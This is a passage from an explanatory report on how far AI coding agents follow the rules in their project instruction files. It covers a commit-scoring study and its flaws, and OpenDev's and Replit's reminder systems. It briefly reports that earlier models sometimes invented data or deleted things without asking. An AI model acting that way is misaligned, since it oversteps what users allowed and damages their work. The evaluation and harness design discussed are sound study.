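| The changed files would show whether the agent complied | 6,552 |
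| The researchers obtained a script to check it | 4,123 |
| At least one commit touched a relevant type of file | 2,053 |

An instruction to run the linter, a program that checks code style, fails the fourth requirement because the finished files don't show whether the agent ran it. The study therefore leaves out many rules about how an agent should work, although a harness could check some of them from its log of tool calls.

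A second model wrote ten candidate scripts for each instruction, along with ten pairs of invented commits. In each pair, one commit followed the instruction and the other broke it. To be accepted, a script had to judge at least two pairs correctly, and another script had to agree with it on most of the pairs it passed. The accepted scripts then made 18,594 checks on real commits.

For the migration rule, such a script could flag any commit that changes an existing file in db/migrations, but it couldn't determine whether the migration had been applied, because its only inputs are the files before and after the commit, the commit message and the branch name. The researchers also chose relevant commits by file type, so a commit that changed an unrelated SQL query would count as a case in which the agent followed the migration rule.

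### Always or never

Agents followed 1,116 of the 2,053 instructions (54.4%) in every commit tested and 766 (37.3%) in none. Only 171 (8.3%) fell in between.

Some of this split is inevitable, since 540 instructions had a single relevant commit and could only score 0% or 100%. But 86.2% of the 819 instructions with at least five commits also scored 0% or 100%. If agents had followed each of these instructions with an independent 60% chance per commit, fewer than 9% would have scored 0% or 100%.

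Faulty scripts are a more serious concern. When one of the researchers checked 94 accepted scripts by hand, only 67 (71.3%) correctly implemented their instruction. The most common fault was treating an example as a requirement. For instance, if a file says to name tests after the feature, as in test_login.py, a faulty script might accept only that exact name. Nearly every commit would then fail, so agents would appear never to follow the rule, and testing more commits would not reveal the mistake. If the same share of all 2,053 scripts were faulty, that would be about 590, compared with 766 instructions that agents apparently never followed. Some faults make a script too lenient, so the number of instructions wrongly counted as never followed is unknown.

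About 62% of the accepted scripts report compliance when they find nothing relevant to check, which inflates the compliance rates. The researchers therefore describe the non-compliance they found as a minimum. However, scripts that are too strict lower the rates, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot calculate the net effect.

The scripts also read whole files, not just the lines the agent changed. If a person broke a naming rule in a file years ago, every later commit to that file can fail because of it. An agent that edits the file five times gets five failures from one old violation, which again makes the results look more extreme.

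Even a correct script can't show that the instruction caused the behaviour. An agent may have used the required naming style because it was standard for the language. Huang and colleagues withheld rules to find out what agents do by default, but nobody can rerun these commits with a line removed from the instruction file.

### Differences between rules and agents

The table shows the categories with at least 30 tested instructions. Each instruction counts equally, however many commits tested it.

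| Category | Instructions tested | Mean compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Build and run | 62 | 69.9% |
| Build | 48 | 67.5% |
| Implementation details | 1,022 | 63.6% |
| Quality | 37 | 63.5% |
| Documentation | 340 | 60.2% |
| Configuration and environment | 99 | 56.3% |
| Testing | 270 | 49.2% |
| Architecture | 40 | 38.2% |
| Development process | 50 | 34.0% |

Agents followed instructions about implementation details more often than those about testing. No other difference between two categories remained significant when the researchers included only instructions with at least three or five commits. Development process, which includes branching and commit message format, had the lowest rate in the table, but only seven of its 50 instructions had five or more commits. The researchers tentatively suggest moving such conventions into commit hooks or automated checks.

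Copilot had a mean compliance rate of 66.0%, compared with 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for Codex. Under the stricter requirements, its lead over Claude Code held but its lead over Codex did not. The agents' users wrote different rules for different projects, so these rates don't rank the agents. The instruction files come from a dataset published in 2025, so the agents were probably older than those in most of the experiments described earlier.

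### Choosing which rules to deliver late

Few instructions had compliance rates in the middle of the range, which is weak evidence that burial under later text isn't the main reason agents broke most of these rules. If it were, agents should follow the same rule in short sessions and break it in long ones, so its compliance rate over many commits would fall in the middle. The evidence is weak because a commit doesn't record how long the session was. A commit also fails if the agent breaks the rule once, so an agent that drops a rule near the end of every session, as in the decline McMillan observed, could appear never to follow it.

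It makes sense for a developer who can add only a few hooks to start with the rules that agents follow inconsistently. The developer can check whether the sessions with failures were long, or whether the agent had read the relevant file many steps earlier. If so, a reminder the next time the agent reads the file might help.

A hook doesn't help with a rule that agents already follow every time. If they also follow the rule when it isn't in the instruction file, the developer can delete it from the file to save space.

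When agents never follow a rule, developers first need to find out why. The rule may not reach the model, it may contradict the user's request, or the script that checks it may be wrong. Showing the agent the rule during the task can still work. It did when Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5.3-Codex feedback about required checks, though that feedback did more than restate the rule.

The researchers warn that compliance with a few rules is weak evidence of compliance with the rest. A team that tests three rules, finds perfect compliance and concludes that its instruction file works may have happened to pick all three from the 54%.

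### How OpenDev inserts reminders

OpenDev, the open-source agent that Bui built, restates instructions when the agent seems about to go wrong. The procedure runs between tool execution and the next request to the model:

1. Eight detectors examine the conversation.
2. If one of them fires, the harness looks up a short template for that situation and fills in details, such as the list of unfinished tasks.
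3. The harness checks how often it has already sent this kind of reminder.
4. If the limit allows, it adds the reminder to the end of the conversation as a user message, and the model reads it before writing its next reply.

The detectors look for these situations:

- A tool call failed and the agent did not retry.
- The agent has made at least five reads in a row.
- It repeats a tool call that was denied.
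- It tries to finish while tasks remain open.
- It keeps working after completing every task.
- It doesn't act on a plan that the user has approved.
- It hasn't used the results from a subagent.
- It ends with an empty message.

The harness sends a reminder about unfinished tasks at most twice and one about recovering from an error at most three times. It announces an approved plan or a completed task list only once. If the agent ignores the last permitted reminder, the harness lets it continue as it chooses.

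Bui added these limits because some reminders had appeared at every step, and the agent got stuck responding to them. He also replaced a general "try again" message with separate advice for six kinds of error. For example, when an edit fails because the file has changed, the agent now gets an instruction to reread the file.

All eight detectors concern an agent's general conduct. None responds to a file path or a project's own rule, so an agent about to edit migration 0042 would not trigger any of them. The reminders also repeat guidance already in the system prompt, so even a proper test would measure the combined effect of repetition and timing.

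Bui says OpenDev works "measurably better" with reminders, but he gives no measurements in the section describing them. His finding that agents comply more with reminders sent as user messages comes from early experiments, and he doesn't give the compliance rates, the number of sessions or the model. Elsewhere he does give numbers, such as a 54% reduction in the peak context taken up by tool results.

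The finding about roles is plausible but surprising, given that some models learn to rank system messages above user messages. That ranking matters most when two messages conflict, and when they agree, a model may be more likely to respond to a recent message that appears to come from the user. The system doesn't seem to apply the finding consistently, since the harness inserts its error-recovery advice as a system message. Developers should test which role works better with their own model.

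### Replit's decision-time guidance

Replit runs a commercial agent that builds applications from users' descriptions. In *Decision-Time Guidance*, a post on Replit's blog, Li, Kumar and colleagues describe how the company inserts short instructions during long sessions. ZenML's *Decision-Time Guidance for Long-Trajectory Agentic Coding Systems* (2026) summarises the method and its results, and adds criticisms.

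Replit began with four or five fixed reminders at the end of the context. According to ZenML, reminders beyond the third or fourth helped less and sometimes did harm. A reminder not to use mock data (invented data used in place of real data) worked less well alongside three or more others. The reminders also competed with the user's own messages.

The company then built a system that chooses among hundreds of instructions. Before each step, a small, cheap model reads the user's messages, recent tool results and signs of repeated errors. It is a *multi-label classifier*, so it can select several instructions, one or none. The harness adds the selected instructions to the end of the context and removes them once the agent has acted.

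One kind of instruction tells the agent that new errors have appeared in the browser's log and that it can read them with a tool. The instruction leaves out the errors to stay short. Another kind appears when the agent seems stuck, such as when it keeps making and undoing the same edit. It prompts the agent to consult a different model, which writes a new plan without seeing the failed attempts.

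Removing an instruction after use keeps old reminders from piling up, and the provider's cache still covers everything that came before it. But the agent can't look back at the instruction. If the harness showed the migration rule at step 80 and the agent returned to migration 0042 at step 90, the classifier would have to select the rule again. The delivery algorithm described earlier keeps a record of rules already shown, so it would wrongly suppress the rule unless the harness cleared that entry when it removed the instruction.

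ZenML reports two figures, which support much narrower claims than the one about overall reliability.

| Claim | Figure | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt at the end of the context makes the agent request more tools in parallel | 15% more tools per loop | The same guidance in the system prompt |
| Leaving the system prompt unchanged lowers costs | 90% | Rewriting the system prompt during the session |
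| Several reminders together can reduce compliance | None | Fewer reminders |
| The full system improves reliability and code quality | None | Not stated |

The 15% increase in tool calls per loop is unusually relevant because the guidance was the same in both places. It suggests that moving text to the end of the context can change what a production agent does. But the message's role may have changed too, and ZenML gives no sample size or margin of error. The guidance also applied throughout the session, so the test didn't involve holding it back until the agent reached a particular file or command. And making more tool calls doesn't show that the agent did better work.

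The cost figure doesn't show whether decision-time guidance is cheaper than a fixed instruction file, which also leaves the cache intact. If cached text costs a tenth of the normal price, reusing it saves 90%, so the figure may just reflect the provider's discount. Bui gives a similar figure, about 88%, for the cached part of OpenDev's system prompt. A full cost estimate would also include the classifier, which runs at every step, and the consultations with a second model. ZenML notes that Replit doesn't report how often these consultations happen.

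Replit set its classifier to select too many instructions rather than too few, reasoning that the agent can ignore irrelevant reminders. But when Replit used fixed reminders, adding more lowered compliance with the one about mock data, so four irrelevant reminders at once might do harm even if an occasional one may not. Missing relevant rules is also a problem, and TellOnce's selector missed more of them as the list grew. There is no comparable figure for Replit's classifier.

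Like OpenDev's reminders, these instructions come from the agent's maker, which writes them after observing common failures, so they would not include one customer's new rule. Replit also expects later models to detect their own mistakes more often and handle more instructions at once, so even an accurate account from January 2026 may overstate how much guidance a current agent needs.

### What builders can and cannot observe

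A company that sees fewer failures after adding reminders doesn't know what would have happened without them. It may have switched to a better model in the same months. ZenML says earlier generations of models sometimes invented data or deleted things without asking. If newer models do this less, part of the improvement in a before-and-after comparison would come from the model but look like an effect of the reminders.

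OpenDev also began shortening tool results, which reduced the output of a long test run from as much as 30,000 tokens to under 100 in most cases. That alone leaves far less text between the system prompt and the agent's next action. Bui doesn't separate the effect of this shortening on compliance from that of the reminders.

The builders also decide what counts as a failure and which results to publish. A team that tried reminders, saw no benefit and removed them has little reason to write about it. Still, the builders' agreement that instructions lose influence in long sessions is some evidence that this happens. Schubart, who built a to-do tool for another coding agent, likewise warns that agents will ignore instructions over time and recommends reminders while they work. But these builders may have read each other's advice, and their agreement about the problem doesn't show how well reminders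 fix it.

Evidence from production agents can show how multiple reminders interact over long sessions with real users. Most of the controlled experiments followed one target rule at a time, so they could not have detected a fourth reminder weakening the first. A test that inserts only one reminder also wouldn't reveal that an agent can get stuck answering the same reminder repeatedly. Real users also change their requests halfway through, and a benchmark with one fixed task doesn't measure the harm done when a reminder distracts the agent from a new request.

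Companies could turn this experience into much stronger evidence by randomly withholding reminders. For each new session, the harness would randomly choose whether to show a particular reminder when its trigger fires or only log the trigger. Comparing what the agent did next in the two groups would show the effect of adding the reminder. To test timing, the harness would instead put the same text at the start of the sessions that don't get the later reminder. A busy service could probably collect enough sessions for some rules without inventing any tasks.
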